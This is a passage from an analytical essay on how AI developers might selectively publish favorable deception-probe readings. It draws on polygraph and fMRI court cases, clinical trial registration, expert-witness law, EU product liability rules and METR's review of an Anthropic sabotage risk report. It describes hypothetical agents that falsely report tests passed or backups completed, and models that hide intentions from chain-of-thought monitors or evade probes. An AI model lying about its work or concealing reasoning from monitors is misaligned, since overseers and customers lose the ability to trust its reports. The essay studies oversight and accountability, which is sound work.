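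Suppose customers know that five developers have each run the same deception probe on a disputed statement, and that the scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but not which developer got which. If none of them publish, customers will assume the average, 0.5, for each. The developer with 0.1 does better by publishing. The average of the others is then 0.6, so the developer with 0.3 publishes, which raises the average of the remaining three to 0.7. The developer with 0.5 publishes next, and then the one with 0.7. Only the developer with 0.9 stays silent, so customers can infer its score.

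The argument requires that the audience knows the company has the information, that disclosing it costs nothing, and that the audience can trust what the company discloses and will interpret it as the company does. In practice, companies withhold a good deal. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains managers' reluctance to release information such as earnings forecasts by dropping the first condition. If shareholders think a manager may have no forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be mistaken for a manager with none.

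The effect is easy to calculate for probes. Let q be the customer's estimate of the probability that the developer ran the probe, and suppose the developer publishes any non-detection and withholds any alarm. The likelihood ratio for silence is then

likelihood ratio = (1 − q + q × sensitivity) / (1 − q + q × false alarm rate).

If the customer is certain that the developer ran the corrected Apollo probe, the developer's silence raises the chance of a lie from 50% to 99%, because the developer would stay silent only if the probe had raised an alarm. If the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran it, silence raises the chance of a lie to 63%. If the customer thinks there is a 10% chance, silence raises it only to 52%.

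Few customers today know whether a given developer runs probes on disputed statements, so they can usually infer little about the model from the developer's silence. Silence should count for more when the developer regularly publishes such readings. Anthropic reported activation readings on its 2026 incidents, including some that were weak evidence against its own model, so if it said nothing about its readings after the next incident, customers could reasonably ask why. A developer that never runs probes, or never reveals that it does, avoids such questions, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to run probes or to hide that they do.

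Dye's point also explains why the best-of-several trick works. If customers knew that the developer had run five probes, they would see a single published non-detection as a very bad sign, because a developer with five non-detections would have published all five. They don't know, so they assume it was the only test. Customers also can't check that a deception probe really gave a score of 0.12 without access to the model's activations, so a developer with good readings can't easily distinguish itself from one that is careless or dishonest about them.

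### A brain scan repeated until it was favorable

Courts have seen selective testing of people. Lorne Semrau ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and the US government charged him with billing for more expensive services than his doctors had provided. He answered that the billing codes were confusing and he had followed them in good faith. According to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), his lawyer approached Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, a company that sold lie detection by brain scan. Laken agreed to test Semrau for free, and nobody told the prosecution. The method, as Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* describes it, assumes that lying takes more activity in three brain regions, so Cephos compared activity there when Semrau denied the accusations and when he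 did not.

Cephos scanned him twice on December 30, 2009. The first scan dealt with the billing codes, and Laken concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive". The second dealt with separate charges about billing for tests of involuntary movements, and Laken concluded that he was "being deceptive". Laken blamed fatigue, wrote shorter questions, and scanned him again on the second subject on the evening of January 12. He concluded this time that Semrau was "not deceptive", and testified that this scan was more valid than the second.

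Fatigue may have spoiled the second scan, which was unfavorable. But Semrau had also mentioned some fatigue after the first, favorable scan, and Laken conceded in cross-examination that it could have made that result inaccurate too. Laken repeated only the unfavorable scan. The jury acquitted Semrau of every charge about the movement tests, the subject of the unfavorable scan, and convicted him on three counts about the billing codes, the subject of the favorable one. The verdict doesn't prove what Semrau believed, but it gives no reason to think the unfavorable scan needed repeating more than the favorable one.

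The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the scans. It called the procedure a "best two out of three re-test" and was particularly troubled by Laken's explanation that the scans wrongly label truthful people as liars around 60% to 70% of the time, because this could justify retesting anyone until a favorable result came up. Another of its reasons for exclusion was that Semrau had "risked nothing", since his side would never have released the results if he had failed.

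An innocent person would have good reason to ask for another scan, since most truthful people would fail the first. But allowing retests makes an eventual pass weaker evidence of truthfulness. Suppose that truthful people pass 35% of scans, in line with Laken's testimony, and that liars pass 5%, an invented figure. A pass on a single scan multiplies the odds of truthfulness by seven. If the defense may scan up to ten times and stop at the first pass, and the results are independent, 99% of truthful people and 40% of liars will eventually pass, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

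The court at least knew there had been three scans, but a customer who receives one reading from a developer usually can't tell whether it was the first or the third.

### The friendly polygrapher

The psychiatrist Martin Orne had warned about privately arranged tests four decades earlier. In *Implications of laboratory research for the detection of deception* (1972), he argued that a polygraph, which records signs of bodily arousal, catches liars largely because they fear getting caught. In one of his laboratory's experiments, volunteers tried to conceal which numbered card they had picked, and the polygraph did hardly better than chance. It did far better with a second group, whom the researchers had told that only intelligent and mature people could fool the machine.

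A guilty client whose own lawyer has hired the examiner knows that a failed test will never be used against him. Orne reasoned that such a client would be less afraid and so harder to catch. He also expected the lawyer's examiner to treat the client with more respect than a police examiner would, and to have been briefed on the evidence of innocence beforehand. His argument became known as the "friendly polygrapher" hypothesis.

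Orne's argument about fear doesn't obviously apply to AI systems. A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, but readings of the activations saved from the original session don't depend on who asks for them later. His second argument applies fully. If lawyers use the tests their clients pass and suppress the ones they fail, a passed test is weaker evidence even if the polygraph is as accurate as ever, for the same reason as in the best-of-several calculation.

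The best-known data against the hypothesis concern only the first argument. In *A Field Study of the 'Friendly Polygraphist' Concept*, Matte and Reuss (1990) looked at 39 tests done for defense lawyers in cases that were later solved. The examiner had scored 34 of the clients as deceptive, and confessions confirmed all 34. Their charts averaged −9.38, and those of 13 guilty suspects tested by the police averaged −9.10 (a lower score is a stronger sign of deception). Matte and Reuss concluded that guilty people feared detection equally in both settings.

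Their sample can't support that conclusion, because it consists of guilty people whom the test had already caught. A guilty client who was calm enough to pass would have had little reason to confess, and would probably have appeared in the study as a truthful client or not at all. Orne had described this problem in the paper that proposed the hypothesis. Once a suspect passes, the police tend to look elsewhere, so they seldom discover that the test was wrong. Matte and Reuss's figures also illustrate his second argument. The defense lawyers had 34 failed tests, which attorney-client privilege allowed them to withhold, and three passed ones they could have shown to a court.

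Matte and Reuss also cite a 1977 study by David Raskin and two colleagues, in which the same examiner judged 78% of defense clients truthful and 76% of the people he tested for law enforcement. Two comparisons of its chart scores pointed, if anything, the opposite way from Orne's prediction. The study is better evidence because it includes people who passed. But the similar pass rates show that guilty clients are no harder to catch only if guilt was about equally common in both groups, and nobody knows whether it was.

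The American Polygraph Association, which published the 1990 study in its journal, represents examiners and has an interest in the answer. Matte also had an interest, as a private examiner who had carried out the 34 defense tests that confessions confirmed, using a technique he had developed. The association has also argued in court for admitting polygraph evidence. Vaughan (2014), *APA Amicus Brief Submitted to Alaska Court of Appeals*, reprints its brief, including a section on the friendly examiner. But the same journal had published Orne's paper, and the flaw in the sample would be just as serious if a disinterested researcher had chosen it.

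In the Alaska case, Thomas Alexander and James Griffith were charged with sexually abusing minors. According to *State of Alaska v. Thomas Henry Alexander*, their lawyers hired Raskin to test them, and he was more than 90% confident that each was telling the truth. Alexander had also passed an earlier private test, but that examiner would not hand over the raw data. The trial judges agreed to admit Raskin's results only if each man also took a test with an examiner the state chose. Griffith took it, apparently failed, and pleaded guilty.

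One case can't show how often private tests pass liars. Experts on both sides agreed that polygraphs fail truthful people more often than they pass liars, so the second result alone would not have proved much, and the guilty plea is the stronger evidence. But if the judges had admitted Raskin's result without the second test, a jury would have heard only that Griffith had passed.

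## Rules for disclosing and checking favorable readings

The Alaska judges required a second examiner, which made it risky for a defendant to rely on a test that only his own side had arranged. Medicine, civil litigation and product liability law have other rules against selective use of results, and similar rules could govern a developer's probe readings. Each would remove only some of the developer's choices.

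### Fixing the method in advance

Drug companies could once run a trial, measure a dozen outcomes and publish the one that came out well. In 2000 the US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and in 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon publish only trials registered before patients enrolled. In each entry, researchers name the trial's primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, before anyone has seen data.

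A developer could register a probe in the same way when it releases a model. In the entry for the billing agent, the developer might promise to run one named truth probe, at a stated layer, whenever a customer disputes a claim that tests passed. It would run the probe over the tokens of the disputed sentence and publish the score and threshold within 30 days, whatever the result. The developer wouldn't have to publish the probe itself. It could deposit a cryptographic hash of the probe file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and later show a reviewer that the probe it used matches.

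This promise would stop a developer from choosing the probe, layer, threshold or rerun after seeing the scores. Because it covers every dispute of that type, it would also stop the developer from publishing only the ones that went well.

Registration seems to have changed what medical researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large heart disease trials funded by a US federal institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 did. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as better ordinary care for the comparison groups, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

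Many researchers still departed from their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. The average trial added 5.4 outcomes without disclosing the additions. The journals published only 23 of the letters. Some sponsors had not reported results at all. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito and colleagues, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% at all. The law allowed daily fines for late results, but regulators had not imposed any.

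A register of probes would need someone to compare each published reading with its entry, and a penalty for missing readings. Each entry would also have to state the probe's miss rate on known lies of the relevant kind. Otherwise, a developer could register a probe that catches 5% of lies, follow the entry faithfully, and clear its agent after the other 95%.

The main drawback of registering probes in advance is rigidity. Models and probes change every few months, so a developer that registers a probe in January may have a much better one by June. Medical researchers may run unplanned analyses if they label them as such, and a developer could do the same with the June probe, as long as it also publishes the January result.

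### Reporting every reading

A developer that registers one probe could still run ten others privately and decide afterward which to mention. A duty to report every reading would prevent this. *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (Gelbach 2014) analyzes such a duty for expert witnesses in US civil cases, where a lawyer can ask several experts the same question and put only the most helpful one on the stand, a practice Gelbach calls expert mining. If a single expert repeated a test until it gave the desired answer, the other side could expose this by questioning the expert about the method. But the federal rules shield experts who do not testify from almost all questions, and in 2014 it was unsettled whether an opponent could learn their names.

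Gelbach's example is a soil test that detects contamination 75% of the time and wrongly reports it in 5% of clean samples. If each side may commission five independent tests, a defendant with contaminated soil has a 76% chance of getting at least one clean result, while a plaintiff has a 23% chance of getting at least one false positive from clean soil. Mining for a favorable result is therefore easier for the defendant. The gap is wider with probes because developers set the thresholds to avoid false alarms. With five independent probes like the corrected Apollo probe, a developer whose agent lied has a 79% chance of at least one non-detection, while a customer whose agent made an honest error has only a 5% chance of at least one alarm.

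Judge Richard Posner proposed that lawyers disclose the names of all the experts they approached. Gelbach supports disclosure but shows that it would not end expert mining, because even conflicting results can be informative. For the same reason, disclosure would not stop developers from mining probes. Suppose the first probe fires on "All tests passed." The developer knows that it must report every result but runs more probes, and none of them fires. The table is based on the corrected Apollo rates and the assumption that the probes err independently.

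| Probes run, first one fired | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie, from 50% | Chance that the later probes all stay silent after a lie | The same after an honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 99% | – | – |
| 2 | 20 | 95% | 27% | 99% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 84% | 7% | 98% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 59% | 2% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 28% | 0.5% | 96% |

When a developer discloses every probe result, extra probes usually clear a developer whose agent made an honest error and almost never clear one whose agent lied. It also doesn't matter whether the developer planned five probes from the start or kept going until the total looked good, because the customer sees all the results. Disclosure would protect the customer considerably less if the probes missed the same lies, so the log should include their joint miss rate.

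Gelbach also considers a stricter rule, under which courts would admit only the first expert a party hired. This would end expert mining but also discard evidence. A party may have a good reason to hire a second expert, such as a badly written first report. Similarly, a developer's first run may have read the wrong tokens. A complete log that gives the reason for each rerun seems better than a ban on reruns.

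Any disclosure rule depends on people admitting to results that nobody else knows about. Gelbach replies that much of the system for exchanging evidence already relies on honor, and that courts can penalize lawyers, who have to appear before them again. A developer could also have the software that reads activations record every run automatically, though an engineer could still copy the data and analyze it elsewhere.

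Deciding what counts as a reading is also hard, because a single probe can produce a score for every token at every layer. The log would have to list each combination of probe, layer, tokens, threshold and rerun that anyone tried. The developer or an expert would have to summarize the log for a customer who doesn't know what a layer is.

Gelbach also discusses legal scholar Christopher Robertson's proposal that an intermediary choose the expert without telling the expert which side is paying. The expert's report would include the number of requests that side had made, so nobody would have to trust its own count. Robertson replied that expert mining is only one part of a wider problem of expert bias. For probes, the intermediary could be a laboratory that keeps several tested probes and picks one itself. The laboratory would need access to the model's activations, which few developers give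 outsiders.

### Opening the whole subject

Federal Rule of Evidence 106 is one of two rules US courts already have for a party that shows only part of its evidence. When one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other may require the court to hear any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness should be considered with it. If the developer showed a jury the page of its internal analysis with the truth probe's 0.91, the customer could insist that the jury also see the next page, which records that a deception probe had fired.

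The customer would first have to know that the next page existed. Rule 106 lets a party add missing context from material it has, but doesn't require the opponent to hand over its files. The customer would have to get those through discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit demand documents from each other.

During discovery, the developer might object that its lawyers commissioned the readings to prepare for the lawsuit. US law generally protects such work, though not the underlying facts, such as what the agent wrote in its log. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), a party that intentionally discloses protected material in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency also loses protection for undisclosed material on the same subject that ought in fairness to be considered together with it. A developer that filed one favorable reading in federal court could therefore have to produce the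 unfavorable ones.

This rule fits selective disclosure closely, because the developer triggers the duty by choosing to rely on a reading. But it applies only in a narrow range of cases, because a press release is neither a court filing nor a disclosure to a federal agency, and most customers will never sue over two failed tests. The parties could also argue about what the "subject" is. Unfavorable readings of the same sentence would surely qualify, but the developer could object to producing readings from the other 39 reports that customers disputed that year.

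A company or trade body could adopt the principle without a lawsuit. Its rule might require anyone who cites an internal reading in public to publish all the other readings of the same statement.

### A test by the other side

Julio Piccinonna worked in waste disposal in South Florida. He told a grand jury that he had never heard of an agreement among garbage companies not to compete for each other's customers, and prosecutors charged him with perjury. Before trial, he asked the government to agree in advance that polygraph results would be admissible. It refused. He took a test anyway, and his examiner concluded that he had told the truth. The trial judge excluded the result because appeals courts in that region had always banned polygraph evidence.

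The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Piccinonna* (1989) dropped the ban and offered two ways to bring in a polygraph. The parties can agree before the test on the procedure, the questions, the examiner and the use of the result. This amounts to registration by two opponents, each with a reason to watch the other. Without an agreement, a party can use a polygraph only to support or attack a witness's testimony. It must give notice and a reasonable opportunity for the opponent's own examiner to run a test on substantially the same questions. A party can offer a passed test to support a witness only after someone has attacked the witness's credibility. The trial judge may still exclude the evidence. Four of the twelve judges objected to the second route because they did not think scientists accepted the polygraph as reliable.

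The chance to run a second test doesn't fix every problem with the first. In *United States v. Gilliard* (11th Cir. 1998), Fred Gilliard, who ran a medical testing company, faced 100 counts of submitting false claims to Medicare and Medicaid. A psychologist he hired gave him a polygraph test, asking among other things whether the incorrect bills were unintentional, and concluded that he was not being deceptive. The government learned of the result but never tested Gilliard itself, and the trial judge excluded the polygraph evidence.

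The appeals court agreed, partly because the psychologist had used a hybrid technique that only one study had tested, on 25 people, and he was one of that study's two researchers. A government expert testified that one element of the technique made fewer innocent people look deceptive but let more guilty people pass. The court also accepted that arguments about the technique could have added a day or more to a four-day trial, and that watching a video of the test was not the same as being there. A different judge, in an *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Exclude Testimony of Polygraph Examiner*, applied *Piccinonna* and let an examiner testify.

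For an AI system, the opponent's test would be more useful than either side's disclosure because it doesn't depend on the developer reporting its own attempts honestly. The customer's expert could run the test without asking anyone if the model's weights are public, but would need several things from the developer if the model is closed.

One record the expert needs is the complete text that the model processed, including the developer's hidden instructions and the model's reasoning. Because activations depend on all the earlier tokens, the expert can use this text and the same version of the model to reproduce nearly the same activations, even if nobody saved them. The developer would have to keep the old version, and developers often retire models within a year or two. The customer should also compare the text with its own copy of the log, in case the developer restores an altered session.

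The expert would also need thousands of labeled examples from the same model to train a probe, and at least some known lies about test results to measure how many the probe misses. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines and run the expert's code in a sealed environment that returns only scores. The developer should not be able to watch the expert's attempts, so a neutral third party might have to operate the environment.

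All this would cost far more than a small company loses on a batch of wrong invoices. Asking the restored model how many tests failed is much cheaper, so a sensible minimum would be to let every customer question it about a disputed session. A full probe test makes sense when the stakes are high or many customers share the cost.

Customers can also report only the results that help them. If an expert runs 69 independent probes on an honest error, and each has a 1% false alarm rate, there is about an even chance that at least one will give a false alarm. A computer can run that many quickly, so the duty to report every reading should apply to both sides.

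### Presuming the worst about withheld evidence

Disclosure duties need a penalty for ignoring them, and the EU's new product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), includes one. Under Article 9, a person who claims compensation for a defective product and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the defendant fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a customer faced with a log of probe runs.

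The billing company could not use this law. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

Suppose instead that a person asks a home assistant agent to back up the family photos and then wipe the disk. The agent falsely reports that the backup succeeded, and the photos are lost. The owner may have a claim under the directive, and the court could order the developer to disclose the session log. Whether the agent lied would hardly matter, because the directive's test is only whether the product provided the safety a person is entitled to expect, so a belief reading would be no defense. But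 the developer's other readings might help the owner, for instance if they showed that the agent often reported backups as complete while internally representing them as failed.

The directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text mistakenly gave December 9, which the EU has since corrected, according to Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). EU countries have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. By September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries had drafts and five had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, but Austria's draft had not reached parliament as a government bill by December 4.

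National rules will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that some countries are creating new disclosure procedures while others are relying on their existing ones. The directive lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity causes a claimant "excessive difficulties" in proving one, but Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive" from their proposals. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that it is still unclear whether courts will presume a defect after a purely technical failure to disclose, or only when key information is missing.

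A similar rule for disputes about deception could be milder. If a developer cites a favorable reading but refuses to show its log, the person deciding would give the reading no weight (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the developer is known to have other readings of the same sentence, the refusal would count against it, as an accused scientist's refusal to hand over research records does under the US misconduct rules. This would work against a developer that hides unfavorable readings, but not one that never took any, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A duty to keep session logs and old model versions for a few years would at least let somebody take the readings later.

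### Outside reviewers

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can see evidence that a developer will not publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how useful this access can be. Anthropic had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. On August 20, 2025, METR received the unredacted draft, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and internal evidence about the models' abilities.

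METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny. One concerned training pressure on the models' chain of thought. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning less reliable evidence of its motives. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may have been honest, but outside questions are useful even then, because a developer can leave out unfavorable evidence that it hasn't looked for.

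METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that concealing a bad goal might not be complex, since a model could do it by instinct, without any written reasoning. It also thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule out that the model knew its alignment was being tested. Among other things, METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on model organisms and on incidents that humans had found, to measure what the monitors miss.

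The checklist could be adapted to probe readings by having a developer confirm in writing that its log includes every reading it took of the disputed statement. METR asked Anthropic to make the checklist accessible to Anthropic's employees so that they could review the company's answers. With similar access to the probe log, an engineer who had run an unlisted probe could notice the omission.

The arrangement still depended heavily on Anthropic. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not verify some of the figures it received or publish the checklist answers. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, though it made no changes. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's public report justified and confirmed that the report marked each of them. The review took ten weeks,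 which is reasonable for a catastrophic risk but too long for an invoice dispute.

Reviewers also rely on employees being able to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. It isn't clear from the public record who is right. But if employees elsewhere conclude that talking to a reviewer could get them fired, reviewers will learn less, whatever the reason for these dismissals. A written agreement on who may tell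 the reviewer what would protect the employees and the company's secrets.

### Secrecy, security and the incentive not to look

Developers have only a weak trade-secret objection to most of these rules. A customer needs the score, the threshold, the error rates and the number of attempts, none of which would help a competitor much. A test by the other side requires more disclosure, but a court or a neutral host can keep the details confidential. A developer that still considers its error rates too valuable to share can decline to cite the reading. That seems fair, and the debt collector in *Owen* likewise gave up citing its training materials to keep them secret.

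Security is a better reason for withholding some details. Someone who has the probe could train a model or write prompts to evade it, and a log from a hacking exercise may describe weaknesses in real systems. Published examples of lies could also enter the training data of later models. METR's review ends with a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter a document out of such data. These risks are good reasons to show the material to a reviewer and not the public, but they hardly justify withholding the number of readings or alarms.

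The strongest objection is that disclosure duties would discourage developers from running probes, which they use to find and fix dishonest behavior before release. If customers could learn of every alarm, a company's lawyers might well advise it to run fewer probes. Similarly, Gelbach notes that US courts protect a lawyer's preparation because lawyers who had to hand over everything would prepare less thoroughly. Drug companies kept running trials after registration became compulsory, but they need trials to get a drug approved. No comparable rule requires most developers to run deception probes.

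A duty that begins only when the developer cites a reading avoids most of this harm. The developer can run as many probes as it likes for its own research, and if the results are bad, it can stay silent about the dispute, just as it could if it had never run them. The drawback is that some lies stay hidden. That drawback is too great for serious incidents, so a legal duty to report them, like California's, should not depend on whether the developer wants to defend itself.

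In ordinary disputes, a customer can get more by contract than by law. Before buying the agent, the billing company could ask for a registered probe with its miss rate, a log of every reading taken in any dispute, and the right to question the restored session. A bank or government department has much more power to negotiate these terms than a company with 48 tests, but once a developer has built the procedures for one large buyer, it can offer them to other customers at little extra cost.
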